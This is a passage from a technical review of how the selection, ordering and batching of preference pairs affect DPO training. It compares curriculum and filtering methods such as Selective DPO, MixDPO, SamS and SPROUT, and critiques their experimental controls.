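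All four models did better when trained on only the easiest 50% of UltraFeedback or 60% of Argilla-7k than when trained on the full dataset in random order. On UltraFeedback, including the hard half lowered the win rate by an average of 9.4 points.

Sorting pairs from easy to hard added little on UltraFeedback. Halfway through the epoch, a sorted run has trained on exactly the same pairs as a shuffled run on the easiest half, but in a different order and grouping, and the two had similar win rates. This comparison is fairly clean, but it covers only differences in difficulty within the easy half. Also, if the learning rate decays, the sorted run at its midpoint has had larger recent updates than the shuffled run at its end, and Gao and colleagues do not state their learning rate schedule.

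They combined the two ideas in a method called Selective DPO, which trains on the easiest half of UltraFeedback in sorted order. These are its win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Method | Mistral-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO | 12.5 | 15.5 |
| SimPO | 20.8 | 20.3 |
| Selective DPO | 28.9 | 25.3 |

The DPO scores come from the paper that introduced SimPO, so the training setups may differ. Selective DPO also tends to produce longer answers, which judges often favour. Correcting for length shrinks its lead over DPO from 16.4 to 12.0 points on Mistral and from 9.8 to 6.7 on Llama. When Pang and colleagues evaluated Llama-3-8B with a different judge, the correction removed the lead (8.85% against 9.37% for DPO), although Selective DPO was still far ahead on the raw win rate.

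Dropping hard pairs hurt math performance. Mistral scored 30.4% on GSM8K after DPO but only 14.5% after Selective DPO. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of half brought the score back to 28.6%. Part of the drop was due to formatting, because the model often found the right answer but wrote it in a conversational style that the test did not accept. But many of the harder pairs involve calculation, so a filter that helps with chat may remove data needed for other tasks.

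Filtering also halves the number of updates, which could itself affect the result. Pang and colleagues avoided this problem by sampling 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs from each of three levels of score gap and training Llama-3-8B on each sample. The pairs with the largest gaps still produced the best model, and those with the smallest gaps produced the worst.

### Mixing random pairs into sorted batches

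In Gao and colleagues' sorted runs, the win rate rose at first and then fell as training reached the hardest pairs. One possible reason was forgetting. If hard pairs differ in kind from easy ones, training on many consecutive batches of only hard pairs might erase what the model had learned earlier, much as training on harmlessness lowered accuracy on helpfulness in the sequential experiments described above.

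They tested this by drawing a share ε of each batch at random from the whole dataset and the rest from the sorted list, so the model kept seeing easy pairs until the end of training. If concentrating hard pairs in the same batches had caused the decline, the mixed batches should have reduced it, but they did no better than the fully sorted ones.

Of the DPO experiments described so far, this one comes closest to testing whether easy and hard pairs should share a batch. It suggests that hard pairs do harm whatever else is in the batch. But it used only Mistral-7B and Argilla-7k, with about 110 updates per run, so forgetting had little time to build up. The mixing was also only partial. With ε = 0.25, for example, one of the last batches would contain 48 pairs from the end of the list and 16 random ones. If 40% of the dataset counts as hard, about 54 of those 64 pairs would still be hard.

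The randomly ordered runs provide broader evidence for the same conclusion. Every batch in them mixes easy and hard pairs in roughly the proportions of the full dataset. With all four models and on both datasets, these runs did worse than the ones without hard pairs, which suggests that mixing does not make hard pairs harmless.

### Are the hard pairs mislabelled or too difficult?

To test whether wrong labels caused the decline, Gao and colleagues swapped the chosen and rejected responses in the hardest 40% of Argilla-7k. The decline remained, and they concluded that label noise was not the main cause. But swapping can be expected to help only if more than half of the hard pairs were mislabelled, so the test can rule out only that extreme case. If 20% of the hard pairs had wrong labels, for example, swapping all of them would leave 80% wrong.

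A more selective correction, in which a reward model identified the pairs to swap, raised DPO's win rate by only 0.6 points on Mistral and 0.4 on Llama. This is better evidence for the conclusion, to the extent that the reward model's judgement on hard pairs can be trusted.

Some of the hardest pairs look mislabelled. In one, the prompt asks for punctuation in a short phrase. The rejected response supplies it, while the chosen one adds an unrequested description of a ferry route. Around the 60th percentile of difficulty, where performance began to decline, the sample pairs have correct labels but involve adding very large numbers or translating Japanese into Filipino. The easiest pairs contrast a sensible answer with one full of giggling and bouncing.

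To test the role of model capacity, Gao and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5 models of three sizes on sorted Argilla-7k and fitted a parabola to the win rate over the course of training. The fitted win rate peaked after 64% of the data for the 3-billion-parameter model, 71% for the 7-billion and 81% for the 14-billion, which suggests that larger models benefit from harder pairs.

In a sorted run, difficulty rises with the number of updates, so a peak could also mean that the model had trained for long enough. A lower learning rate should then have delayed the peak, but when Gao and colleagues varied the learning rate on Mistral, the decline neither shrank nor moved. They also found that a 7-billion-parameter model did slightly worse with a difficulty ranking made by 3-billion-parameter models than with its own, as expected if difficulty depends on the model.

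### MixDPO

Pang and colleagues argue against discarding hard pairs, because the trouble comes from the DPO loss and the pairs are still useful for imitation. Their method, MixDPO, sorts UltraFeedback by score gap, from largest to smallest, and applies DPO to all pairs with a gap of at least 0.5. It then trains on the remaining 7,387 pairs with a supervised loss that raises the probability of the chosen response and ignores the rejected one, so the rejected responses in these pairs cannot cause likelihood displacement.

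| Llama-3-8B | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | AlpacaEval 2, raw | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 9.37 | 16.77 | 20.4 |
| Selective DPO | 8.85 | 30.43 | 20.5 |
| MixDPO | 14.42 | 36.65 | 16.6 |

MixDPO won clearly on AlpacaEval 2 but lost to plain DPO on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of demanding user requests. On Mistral-7B, it beat DPO by 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2's length-corrected score and by 0.2 points on Arena-Hard.

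Pang and colleagues report that sorting alone also improved AlpacaEval scores. But most baselines in their main comparison are models released with SimPO, so differences in training may account for part of the gap.

The results are also very sensitive to which pairs go to the supervised stage. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1, which sends 18,653 pairs to that stage, lowered the length-corrected score to 6.48, below that of plain DPO. A threshold of 1.5 lowered it to 3.80, no better than the model's score before preference training. In another test, Pang and colleagues changed which pairs received the supervised loss by swapping the hardest tenth of the pairs with the next hardest tenth, and the score fell from 14.42 to 8.72.

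Two other measures of difficulty, the gap in a reward model's scores and the distance between the responses' embeddings, gave 7.05 and 8.75 respectively. Those runs used a learning rate ten times lower, so they are weak evidence about which measure is best. Overall, the results suggest that MixDPO's advantage depends more on a particular choice of pairs for the supervised loss, and perhaps on chance, than on a general benefit of going from easy to hard.

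### A curriculum in two dimensions

*Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization* (Li, Geng and colleagues, 2026) has better controls and gives more support to ordering pairs by difficulty. Li, Geng and colleagues estimate a prompt's complexity by sampling ten responses and computing how much their perplexity (how surprising a text is to a model) varies under a fixed language model. They measure a pair's difficulty by the score gap between its two responses. They divide each measure into three levels, which gives a grid of nine cells, and train on one cell at a time.

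They tried several routes through the grid. The best fixed routes moved diagonally, so prompts and comparisons became harder at the same time. In another version, the model's progress on held-out pairs determined the next cell.

The most useful control is a random curriculum. It has the same nine stages and the same training procedure, but assigns pairs to stages at random. These are the Arena-Hard scores, averaged over five seeds:

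| Training | UltraFeedback, Llama-3-8B | OpenAssistant, Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 35.2 | 30.5 |
| Random curriculum | 34.5 | 29.5 |
| Curriculum by prompt complexity | 35.9 | 30.8 |
| Curriculum by score gap | 38.5 | 33.2 |
| Diagonal curriculum | 41.2 | 35.8 |
| Next cell chosen during training | 41.8 | 36.5 |

The diagonal curriculum beat the random one by 6.7 points on UltraFeedback. Chance is an unlikely explanation, since the standard deviations are about one point or less. Human judges also preferred answers from the model trained with the diagonal curriculum to those from standard DPO, by 58% to 27%.

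The control shows that dividing training into stages does not produce the gain by itself. It does not separate the effect of order from the effect of grouping, because the random curriculum mixes difficulties within batches while the diagonal one mostly keeps them in separate batches. A run with the same nine cells in random order would have helped separate the two effects.

The reference model is another complication. Li and colleagues replace it with the current model whenever the two drift too far apart, and each replacement restores saturated pairs to full weight, as in the sequential experiments. The random curriculum uses the same rule, but how often the reference is replaced depends on how fast the model changes. If easy pairs with consistent labels make the model drift faster, as they might, the easy-to-hard curriculum would replace the reference more often and so also get more effective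 training from the same data.

Li and colleagues also varied how sharply the stages were separated. By default, each stage adds random pairs from the previous cell, equal in number to 20% of the current cell. Arena-Hard scores were 39.8 without these extra pairs, 41.2 with 20% and 40.8 with 40%. Some mixing across neighbouring levels of difficulty may help, in contrast to Gao and colleagues' result. But the extra pairs are repeats, so they add updates as well as variety, and the 1.4-point gain is less than two standard deviations.

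Li and colleagues also report that the curriculum makes DPO more robust to noise. After they reversed 20% of the labels at random, standard DPO lost 0.47 points on MT-Bench, a conversation test scored from 1 to 10, while DPO with the curriculum lost 0.30. They attribute this to the curriculum naturally filtering out noise. But neither of their measures depends on which response is labeled "chosen", since the score gap is an absolute difference. Reversed pairs would therefore fall evenly across the nine cells, so the curriculum could not have filtered them out.

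### Does lower gradient variance explain the gain?

Li and colleagues justify their two dimensions with an argument about noise in the gradient. If a pair's weight w = σ(−m) and its direction vector g vary independently, the variance of the gradient across pairs is roughly proportional to

(mean of w)² · variance of g + (mean of ‖g‖²) · variance of w

They argue that complex prompts increase the first term, because the model is unsure how to respond, and that pairs with a small score gap increase the second. The margin for such pairs stays near zero, and the weight supposedly swings between 0 and 1.

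The second part of the argument is overstated. A margin near zero gives a weight near 0.5, and the weights would range from 0.95 to 0.05 only if margins ranged from about −3 to 3. A weaker version holds. The logistic function is steepest at zero, so a given spread of margins around zero produces about 2.4 times as much spread in the weights as the same spread around 2.

To check the argument, Li and colleagues measured the variance of gradient lengths in each cell during standard DPO. They call the score gap pairwise distinguishability (PD).

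| Variance (× 10⁻⁴) | Low PD | Mid PD | High PD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple prompts | 1.82 | 2.45 | 3.71 |
| Medium prompts | 3.25 | 4.18 | 5.62 |
| Complex prompts | 5.91 | 7.34 | 9.85 |

The columns, read literally, contradict the theory because variance is highest for the pairs that are easiest to tell apart, whereas the text associates high variance with a low PD.

The labels are probably difficulty ranks. Li and colleagues number their PD levels so that the lowest rank has the largest score gap. They also say that complex prompts tend to have smaller score gaps, and they report a small positive correlation between complexity and PD. These two claims fit together only if a high PD means a high rank. If the columns are ranks, "High PD" means the least distinguishable pairs, and the table is consistent with the theory.

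Even then, lower variance would not explain why the curriculum works. As the two-cluster example in the section on stochastic gradient descent showed, batches from one group can have similar gradients and still estimate the gradient for the whole dataset poorly. The curriculum also only delays the noisy pairs, so any benefit must come from what changes before it uses them, such as the state of the model or the learning rate.

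### Reversed and shuffled curricula

Lin and colleagues tested the order of stages more directly, although they trained a reward model and then used reinforcement learning instead of DPO. They controlled difficulty through how they generated the responses. For the easiest pairs, they prompted the model for one good response and one bad one. For the hardest, they took two ordinary samples and had a larger model choose between them. Intermediate pairs combined an ordinary sample with a deliberately good or bad response.

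These four stages, with the same data throughout, can come in any order. GPT-4o judged each final model against its base model on harmlessness, helpfulness and summarization. The average win rates were:

| Order of the stages | Gemma-1-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to hard | 91% | 93% | 96% |
| Shuffled | 84% | 86% | 90% |
| Hard to easy | 79% | 81% | 89% |

All three rows keep the stages intact, so pairs of similar difficulty stay together and mainly the order changes. This makes the comparison the cleanest evidence that order can matter. It is weak evidence about grouping, because no run fully mixed the same pairs. One variant gradually replaced easy pairs with hard ones, so its middle phases contained both. It scored 5 to 6 points lower on average than the easy-to-hard curriculum, but it lacked the pairs of intermediate difficulty, so the data differed too.

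Order may have mattered because of the kind of text the reward model trained on last, rather than because of difficulty. During reinforcement learning, the reward model has to score ordinary samples from the language model, and the hardest stage consists of ordinary samples. Training from easy to hard therefore ends on the kind of text the reward model will score, while the reverse order ends on responses deliberately written to be good or bad. DPO has no separate reward model, so this advantage might not carry over.

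Lin and colleagues also compared their four loosely defined stages with a curriculum that sorts the same pairs more strictly, by the reward model's score gaps. The two curricula performed about equally well, although difficulty overlapped much more between the looser stages. The researchers suggest that a moderate range of difficulty within each stage may even improve generalization.

### Why the studies disagree

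The studies compare different things under the name of curriculum learning. In each of these four comparisons, the selection of pairs was the same or nearly so:

| Comparison | What differed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues: easiest half, sorted or shuffled | Order and grouping | About equal |
| Gao and colleagues: sorted batches, with or without random pairs | Mainly grouping | About equal |
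| Li and colleagues: stages by difficulty or at random | Order, grouping and perhaps reference updates | 6.7 points better by difficulty |
| Lin and colleagues: stages easy to hard or shuffled | Order | 6 to 7 points better easy to hard |

Held-out loss and the score gap can also classify different pairs as hard. Held-out loss is high when a model trained on other pairs prefers the rejected response, so high-loss pairs tend to be mislabeled or to require skills the model lacks. Pairs with a small score gap contain responses of similar quality. A pair with a large score gap but a reversed label would be hard by held-out loss and easy by score gap. Gao and colleagues found that score gaps overlapped heavily between easy, medium and hard pairs, and consider them a weak guide to held-out loss. Pang and colleagues report a clear correlation on UltraFeedback, but many pairs could still rank differently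 under the two measures. Excluding hard pairs may therefore help more when held-out loss defines them.

The learning rate offers another explanation, and it could reconcile the two camps. Pang and colleagues and Li and colleagues both use a cosine schedule, which lowers the rate slowly at first, quickly in the middle and slowly again near zero. A sorted dataset then gives the hard pairs much smaller updates. With a warm-up over the first tenth of training, and one schedule for the whole run, the total learning rate divides as follows:

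| Arrangement | Easiest third | Middle third | Hardest third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffled, any schedule | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| Sorted, linear decay | 51% | 37% | 12% |
| Sorted, cosine decay | 54% | 39% | 7% |

Under Adam, the learning rate largely determines how far each update moves the model. A run sorted from easy to hard with cosine decay is therefore close to a shuffled run that leaves out most of the hardest third. In a nine-stage curriculum, the last and hardest stage would get about 0.3% of the learning rate summed over training. The gains that Li and colleagues credit to order could come partly from selection, which Gao and colleagues found to have a larger effect. A reversed curriculum could do badly for the same reason, because it would give the hardest third more than half of the summed learning rate.

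The calculation cannot account for everything. Gao and colleagues' sorted runs got worse near the end, so the hard pairs still changed the model enough to harm it. MixDPO's two stages may also have separate learning-rate schedules, since under a single schedule the supervised stage would hardly change the model. A sorted run with a constant learning rate would show how much of the benefit remains when hard pairs get full-size updates.

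Even that run would not show whether grouping pairs by difficulty matters. None of these studies filled each batch with pairs of similar difficulty and then shuffled the batches, which would have kept hard pairs together without moving them to the end of training.

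## Does choosing pairs inside each batch during training help?

Using a learned rule to drop half of each batch has improved DPO on fixed datasets, particularly when the data were poor. The rule scores each pair separately, so the gain probably comes from which pairs are dropped rather than from how the remaining ones combine. In online DPO, where the model writes new responses throughout training, choosing pairs by the model's uncertainty was not consistently better than choosing them at random.

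Fixed filters, such as the one in Selective DPO, remove pairs before training starts. Huang, Ban and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adaptive Batch-Wise Sample Scheduling for Direct Preference Optimization* that the selection should change as the model learns. They tracked 16 pairs over 30,000 training steps and found that the pairs' relative losses shifted. Their method, SamS (Sample Scheduling), learns which pairs to keep. β-DPO's batch filter also adapts, but it uses a fixed formula.

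### How SamS works

SamS trains a small scoring network alongside the language model. In the main experiments, each round has four steps:

1. Draw 64 random pairs and run the language model on them. This gives each pair's DPO loss and its hidden vectors at every layer.
2. Use these losses to judge the previous round's choice, and train the scorer on the result.
3. Have the scorer predict a reward for each of the 64 pairs from its hidden vectors.
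4. Update the language model on the 32 pairs with the highest predictions.

Step 2 needs no extra pass through the language model. A run took 2.4 hours, compared with 2.3 for ordinary DPO, and used about 18% less memory because only half the pairs went through the backward pass.

The scorer consists of two networks. One predicts a pair's reward and the other predicts the first one's error, which steers SamS towards pairs it may have underrated. The reward itself is

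reward = γ · σ(r_batch) + (1 − γ) · σ(r_pair)

where γ, between 0 and 1, balances the two parts. For the batch-level part, let S_t be the sum of exp(loss) over all 64 pairs in batch t, measured just before the model trains on any of them. Then

r_batch = (S_t − S_{t+1}) / max(S_t, S_{t+1})

The pair-level part is

r_pair = g(m) + 1 − g(log π(y_c | x))

where g rescales values to lie between 0 and 1. The first term favours pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin, which steers it away from ambiguous or mislabelled ones. The second favours chosen responses that the model considers unlikely. Huang and colleagues include it to counter likelihood displacement. It also favours long responses, whose log-probabilities are usually lower.

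### What the scorer can learn

The batch-level reward compares losses on two different sets of pairs, so it rises whenever the next batch happens to be easier. In a rough calculation, this chance variation is much larger than the effect of an update. For DPO, exp(loss) equals 1 + e^(−m). If margins are normally distributed with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1, S_t averages 128, and the difference in S_t between two random batches has a standard deviation of about 15. An update that raises every margin by 0.03, the figure estimated earlier for a batch's own pairs in the HelpSteer3 runs, lowers S_t by only about 2.

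Averaging over many rounds would reduce this noise, but the reward is also biased. An average pair adds 2 to S_t, while a pair with a margin of −2 adds 8.4 and so raises its own reward even if the update achieves nothing. Measuring the loss on the same held-out pairs before and after each update would avoid both problems but would take more computation.

All the pairs selected in one round share the same r_batch, so only r_pair distinguishes them. σ(r_pair) can also range from 0.50 to 0.88, whereas chance differences in this example typically move σ(r_batch) by about 0.03. Unless γ is close to 1, the scorer therefore mainly learns to predict r_pair. But step 1 already supplies the margin and the log-probability, so the software could compute r_pair directly and rank the pairs without a scorer. The ablations do not include this simpler rule.

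SamS defines a subset's reward as the sum of its pairs' rewards, so it can't favor particular combinations of pairs. If two nearly identical pairs score 0.8 each and a quite different pair scores 0.7, SamS selects the two similar pairs when it has to choose two. Choosing within random batches is also close to filtering the whole dataset by the current scores. In a batch of 64 random pairs, the cutoff for the top 32 typically falls within about 6 percentile points of the dataset's median, so a pair well above the median is selected regardless of what else is in its batch.

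Other selection rules, like the gradient-matching methods described earlier, account for overlap between pairs. *ActiveDPO* (2025), which chooses pairs for people to label, gives less weight to gradient directions that earlier choices already cover. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) compares two older approaches on Anthropic's dialogues, choosing 50 pairs to label at a time. D-optimal design, which spreads its choices so that together they give a precise estimate of the model's parameters, did well early and then stalled. Uncertainty sampling, which picks the pairs whose labels the model is least sure of, started slowly and improved later. Combining the two criteria worked best. However, these methods choose which pairs to label, and the experiments do not test which pairs should share an update.

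### What SamS gained

Huang and colleagues compared SamS with ordinary DPO and with DPO on a random half of each batch. The table shows AlpacaEval 2 win rates for models trained on UltraFeedback prompts, with preference pairs built from each model's own responses.

| Pairs used from each batch of 64 | Mistral-7B, length-corrected | Mistral-7B, raw | Llama-3-8B, length-corrected | Llama-3-8B, raw |
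|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 64 | 26.8 | 24.9 | 40.3 | 37.9 |
| Random 32 | 25.2 | 23.8 | 37.5 | 36.2 |
| 32 chosen by SamS | 33.6 | 36.2 | 42.2 | 40.5 |

Compared with training on a random half of each batch, SamS reportedly raised the raw win rate by 3.0 to 12.4 points and the length-corrected rate by 5.5 to 8.4, although the table shows a length-corrected gain of 4.7 for Llama-3. Using a random half is the right way to control for the number of pairs per update, but anyone deciding whether to use SamS would otherwise train on all 64 pairs. Compared with that, the gains on Llama-3 shrink to 1.9 and 2.6 points. SamS beat the best competing method in each of four settings by 0.4 to 6.3 points in length-corrected win rate.

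A stronger reward model labelled the pairs in two of those settings. Huang and colleagues report that SamS had a smaller advantage there, and they describe SamS as a way to compensate for imperfect data.

They also reversed 20% of the labels at random and trained Pythia-2.8B on two datasets, Anthropic's dialogues and SHP. The table shows approximate accuracy on held-out pairs.

| Training | Anthropic, original | Anthropic, 20% reversed | SHP, original | SHP, 20% reversed |
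|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 64% | 58% | 68% | 64% |
| DPO with SamS | 67% | 64% | 70% | 68% |

Simple filtering could explain this robustness. A batch of 64 contains about 13 reversed pairs. Most soon have negative margins and therefore low rewards, so SamS can drop all 13 and still discard 19 others.

Accuracy also varied with the share of pairs kept. On Anthropic's dialogues, it was 63% when SamS kept a quarter of each batch, 67% with half, 68% with three quarters and 64% with the whole batch. These runs also differ in the number of pairs per update, and separating that effect from the choice of pairs would require a comparison with random subsets of the same sizes. Removing the error-predicting network lowered accuracy from 67% to 65%.

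SamS and Selective DPO gave similar results on Llama-3, with length-corrected win rates of 42.2 and 41.7. Combining them raised the rate to 46.5, with SamS keeping 75% of each batch drawn from the easiest half of the data. So SamS may do more than remove the hard pairs that a fixed filter would catch, although the comparison lacks a control that keeps a random 75% of each batch.

### Random choice in online DPO

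*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) compares random selection with active preference learning in online DPO. At each step, the current model writes several responses per prompt, a selection rule picks pairs of them, and a judge (a reward model or another language model) labels the pairs. Active preference learning first keeps the prompts on which the model is most uncertain, then the pairs with the largest absolute difference in implicit reward.

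The experiments covered four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained on harmlessness, helpfulness and general instructions. Each setting used 10,000 examples, 625 training steps, batches of 64 and three random seeds. The judges were three reward models of varying quality and three versions of GPT-5. The same judge labelled the training pairs and scored the final model against its starting point.

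Across 27 combinations of task, judge and model, random choice had the higher average win rate in 17. With GPT-5 judges, it won all six comparisons:

| Task and judge | Model | Random (%) | Active (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5 | 78.5 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1 | 66.4 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Gemma-2B | 68.5 | 65.1 |
| Instructions, GPT-5-nano | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.4 | 49.1 |
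| Instructions, GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 58.1 | 51.6 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7 | 49.0 |

Active selection also took about 20 times as long per cycle of choosing data and updating, 181 seconds against 9.

Active selection's advantage was stability in some settings. Models trained against reward models sometimes collapsed. In one run, Gemma-2B ended up giving only empty responses while its win rate rose above 70%. Average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than nine points in six of the 27 combinations with random choice and in three with active selection. Usually only some seeds caused the fall.

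Active selection may have changed the models less, which would explain both the lower win rates and the fewer collapses. The rule picks pairs with large differences in implicit reward before the judge has labelled them. If the judge agrees with the model's ranking, the pair starts with a large margin and so gets little weight, though Adam would partly offset this. Oh and colleagues instead suggest that a model's fresh responses are already varied and informative, which leaves little for selection to improve.

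Oh and colleagues tested only one active selection rule, so their study does not rule out that selection can help in online DPO. In *The Crucial Role of Samplers in Online Direct Preference Optimization*, Shi et al. (2025) prove that, with exact gradients, uniform sampling converges linearly (the error shrinks by a constant factor per step), while their sampler converges quadratically (the error is roughly squared at each step). But their result concerns how to draw responses, whereas Oh and colleagues tested which of the drawn pairs to keep.

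### Preference variance

Selection can also happen at the level of prompts. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Role of Preference Variance in Preference Optimization*, rank prompts before training by how strongly a reward model distinguishes between possible responses. For each prompt, the language model writes five responses. The reward scores give the probability p_ij = σ(r_i − r_j) that response i beats response j, and the preference variance is

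PVar(x) = average over all pairs of (p_ij − ½)²

It is zero if all the responses score the same, and it cannot exceed 0.25. With only two responses, a reward difference of 0.2 gives 0.0025 and a difference of 2 gives 0.145.

Guo and colleagues justify the measure with a theorem that the length of a prompt's DPO gradient is at most a constant times the cube root of the prompt's preference variance. This variance is computed from the implicit rewards of the model being trained. The theorem does not describe training on labelled pairs, because its proof draws the "chosen" and "rejected" responses independently from the model and ignores the labels. For example, all implicit rewards are zero at the first update, so the variance is zero and the theorem implies no gradient, although labelled pairs do produce one. A second theorem uses a reward model's rewards instead, but adds error terms that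 can be large.

The experiments don't depend on the proof. Guo and colleagues trained models on the half of the prompts with the highest variance, a random half, and the half with the lowest. These are length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2:

| Model and prompts | Highest half | Random half | Lowest half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, UltraFeedback | 36.2 | 34.9 | 34.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Chatbot Arena | 36.2 | 33.6 | 32.9 |
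| Mistral-7B, UltraFeedback | 31.2 | 31.0 | 30.1 |
| Mistral-7B, Chatbot Arena | 32.5 | 29.1 | 28.2 |

The highest half scored best each time, but it beat the random half by only 0.2 to 3.4 points. Guo and colleagues put the standard error of each score at 1 to 2 points, so the consistency of the results is more convincing than any single comparison.

In another experiment, training on the top 10% of UltraFeedback prompts gave a length-corrected win rate of 34.3, compared with 32.5 for the full dataset. Both runs lasted two epochs, so the full run made ten times as many updates. Part of the gain could come from shorter training, which the experiment didn't test by also training on a random 10% of prompts.

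### Top-scoring prompts or varied batches

The closest test of whether the best individual choices make the best batch is in image generation. In *SPROUT*, Hu, Mehra and Mussmann (2026) trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with a preference loss that compares 24 images generated from the same prompt. Each of 100 updates used eight prompts from a pool of 50,000. A simple regression on the text of earlier prompts predicted the gradient norm each new prompt would produce.

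Hu and colleagues then compared two rules for choosing prompts based on the predictions. One takes the eight highest-scoring prompts. The other, which SPROUT uses, goes through the pool in random order and accepts each prompt with a probability between 0.1 and 1 that rises with its score. They also tried both rules with the variance of the images' rewards as the score. The table shows the change in the average benchmark score over the course of training, relative to uniform sampling. Values are in thousandths, with 95% intervals over three seeds.

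| Predicted quantity | Top eight | Random acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient length | +8.0 (−15.3 to +31.2) | +14.3 (+5.8 to +22.7) |
| Reward variance | −20.1 (−141.9 to +101.7) | +9.7 (+5.7 to +13.8) |
| Reward variance, using only the previous update's data | +3.1 (−9.4 to +15.5) | +8.2 (−3.9 to +20.2) |

Random acceptance did better in every row, but comparing runs with the same seed shows a clear difference between the two rules only in the last row. One of the top-eight runs in the second row collapsed. SPROUT matched uniform sampling's best score in less than half as many updates. With 16 prompts per update, its average advantage was smaller and the interval included zero.

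The top-eight rule failed because it repeated prompts too often, not because it lacked informative ones. One variant that used reward variance gained almost nothing, even though 87% of its prompts produced unusually varied rewards by the standard of uniform sampling, compared with 56% for SPROUT. With gradient length as the score, the rule used only 279 to 461 distinct prompts in a run, against about 790 for random acceptance, and repeated one prompt up to 78 times.

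This is good evidence that a prompt's value depends on what else the model trains on, but not that the other prompts in the same batch are what matter, because the top-eight rule made the whole run less varied, not just each batch. Hu and colleagues also found that gradients from different prompts in SPROUT's batches were almost perpendicular. The squared length of the summed gradient was on average 1.01 times the sum of the individual squared lengths, whereas eight identical gradients would give a ratio of 8. The prompts in a batch therefore barely reinforced or cancelled one another, which suggests that coverage over the whole run matters more. Hu and colleagues did not report this ratio for top-eight batches, where it could be higher.

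*Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) also replaces a fixed selection with sampling. It optimizes a probability distribution over possible comparisons and draws the pairs to label from that distribution.

### Better pairs or better combinations?

Most of the evidence suggests that SamS helps by choosing better individual pairs rather than better combinations of them. Its objective doesn't account for how pairs combine, its advantage shrinks when the data are better, and its robustness to reversed labels is what we would expect from filtering out bad pairs.

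Wrong labels may not be the main fault SamS has to correct. Huang and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo review about 2,000 of Anthropic's preference pairs. It identified a wrong ranking as the main problem in only 18, but flagged the chosen response itself as harmful, dishonest or unhelpful in 388. Pan and colleagues found that the quality of chosen responses affects DPO far more than the quality of rejected ones, so removing pairs with poor chosen responses should help however the rest are grouped. It is less clear that SamS finds these pairs, since its reward measures margin and likelihood, not quality.

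A replay experiment could separate the two explanations. The experimenter would record the 32 pairs that SamS uses in each update, then retrain the same starting model on those pairs after shuffling them among, say, ten neighbouring updates. Each pair would be used at almost the same point in training, but alongside mostly different pairs. If the replayed model did as well as the original, the gain would come from which pairs SamS keeps and roughly when it uses them. If it did worse by more than the normal variation between runs, the combinations would matter too. The test would reveal more about a rule that penalizes overlap within a batch, because such a rule chooses each pair partly by what else is in the batch.

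## How can the effect of batch makeup be separated from batch size, data choice and chance?

To isolate the effect of batch makeup, an experimenter has to regroup the same pairs, shuffle the order of the batches and repeat every run with several seeds. None of the DPO studies described so far does all of this. Even the mixed-batch test by Gao and colleagues changed both which pairs shared a batch and when many of them appeared in training. The best model for such an experiment comes from speech research, where an apparent benefit of grouping disappeared once the researchers changed how they averaged the loss.

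### Separating grouping from order

In *Rethinking Length-Based Training*, Song, Shi and colleagues (2026) trained a small, 87-million-parameter model to predict recorded speech, a different task from preference optimization. A program called Mimi had converted the speech into discrete tokens. Speech researchers often train on short recordings first, but sorting by length changes both the order of the recordings and which ones share a batch, so they tested the two changes separately. Each row of the table averages eight seeds, and lower perplexity is better.

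| First epoch | Later epochs | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Random batches | Random batches | 31.857 |
| Batches of similar length, in random order | Random batches | 31.682 |
| Batches of similar length, shortest first | Random batches | 31.801 |
| Batches of similar length, shortest first | Same as first epoch | 32.082 |

The first two rows differ only in grouping, which lowered perplexity by 0.175. The second and third rows use identical batches in the first epoch and differ only in order. Putting short batches first raised perplexity by 0.120. Comparing only the first and third rows would have shown a drop of 0.055, which researchers would probably have wrongly credited to the short-to-long order.

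In separate runs, Song and colleagues fixed the batches for all 12 epochs and varied only their order. Compared with shuffling the batches, ordering them from short to long in every epoch raised perplexity by 0.654, and ordering them from long to short raised it by 2.911. Order can therefore easily hide a grouping effect of 0.175.

The main comparison used early stopping, so some runs with random batches made 1,662 updates, while all the runs that began with grouped batches made 1,939. A DPO version should use the same number of updates for every run.

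### How loss normalization can imitate a grouping effect

Like the supervised training code described earlier, these runs averaged the loss over all the tokens in a batch, so each token's weight was one divided by the number of tokens in its batch. Suppose a dataset has two recordings of 50 tokens and two of 200, and each batch holds two recordings.

| Batches | Weight of a token in a short recording | Weight of a token in a long recording | Short recordings' share of the total weight |
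|---|---|---|---|
| One short and one long in each | 1/250 | 1/250 | 20% |
| Short with short, long with long | 1/100 | 1/400 | 50% |

Regrouping changes the training objective here because it gives short recordings more weight. In the Mimi data, grouping gave tokens in the shortest quarter of recordings about 2.9 times the weight of tokens in the longest quarter.

To test whether this explained the gain, Song and colleagues replaced the varying divisor with a constant, which gives every token the same weight in every batch. Perplexity barely changed with random batches (−0.001) but rose by 0.198 with grouped batches. Grouping no longer helped, as perplexity was now 0.024 higher than with random batches, a difference that was not statistically significant (reported p = 0.18). That p-value implies a 95% interval from about −0.014 to +0.062, which excludes anything close to the original gain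 of 0.175.

Two other speech tokenizers support this explanation. Their sequences were much more uniform in length, so the weights could not differ much, and grouping had almost no effect (−0.001 and +0.015).

The standard DPO loss avoids this problem, but some preference methods add a supervised term that raises the probability of a good response. If the software averages that term over the tokens in a batch, grouping examples by length, or by any topic that correlates with length, will change how much weight each response gets.

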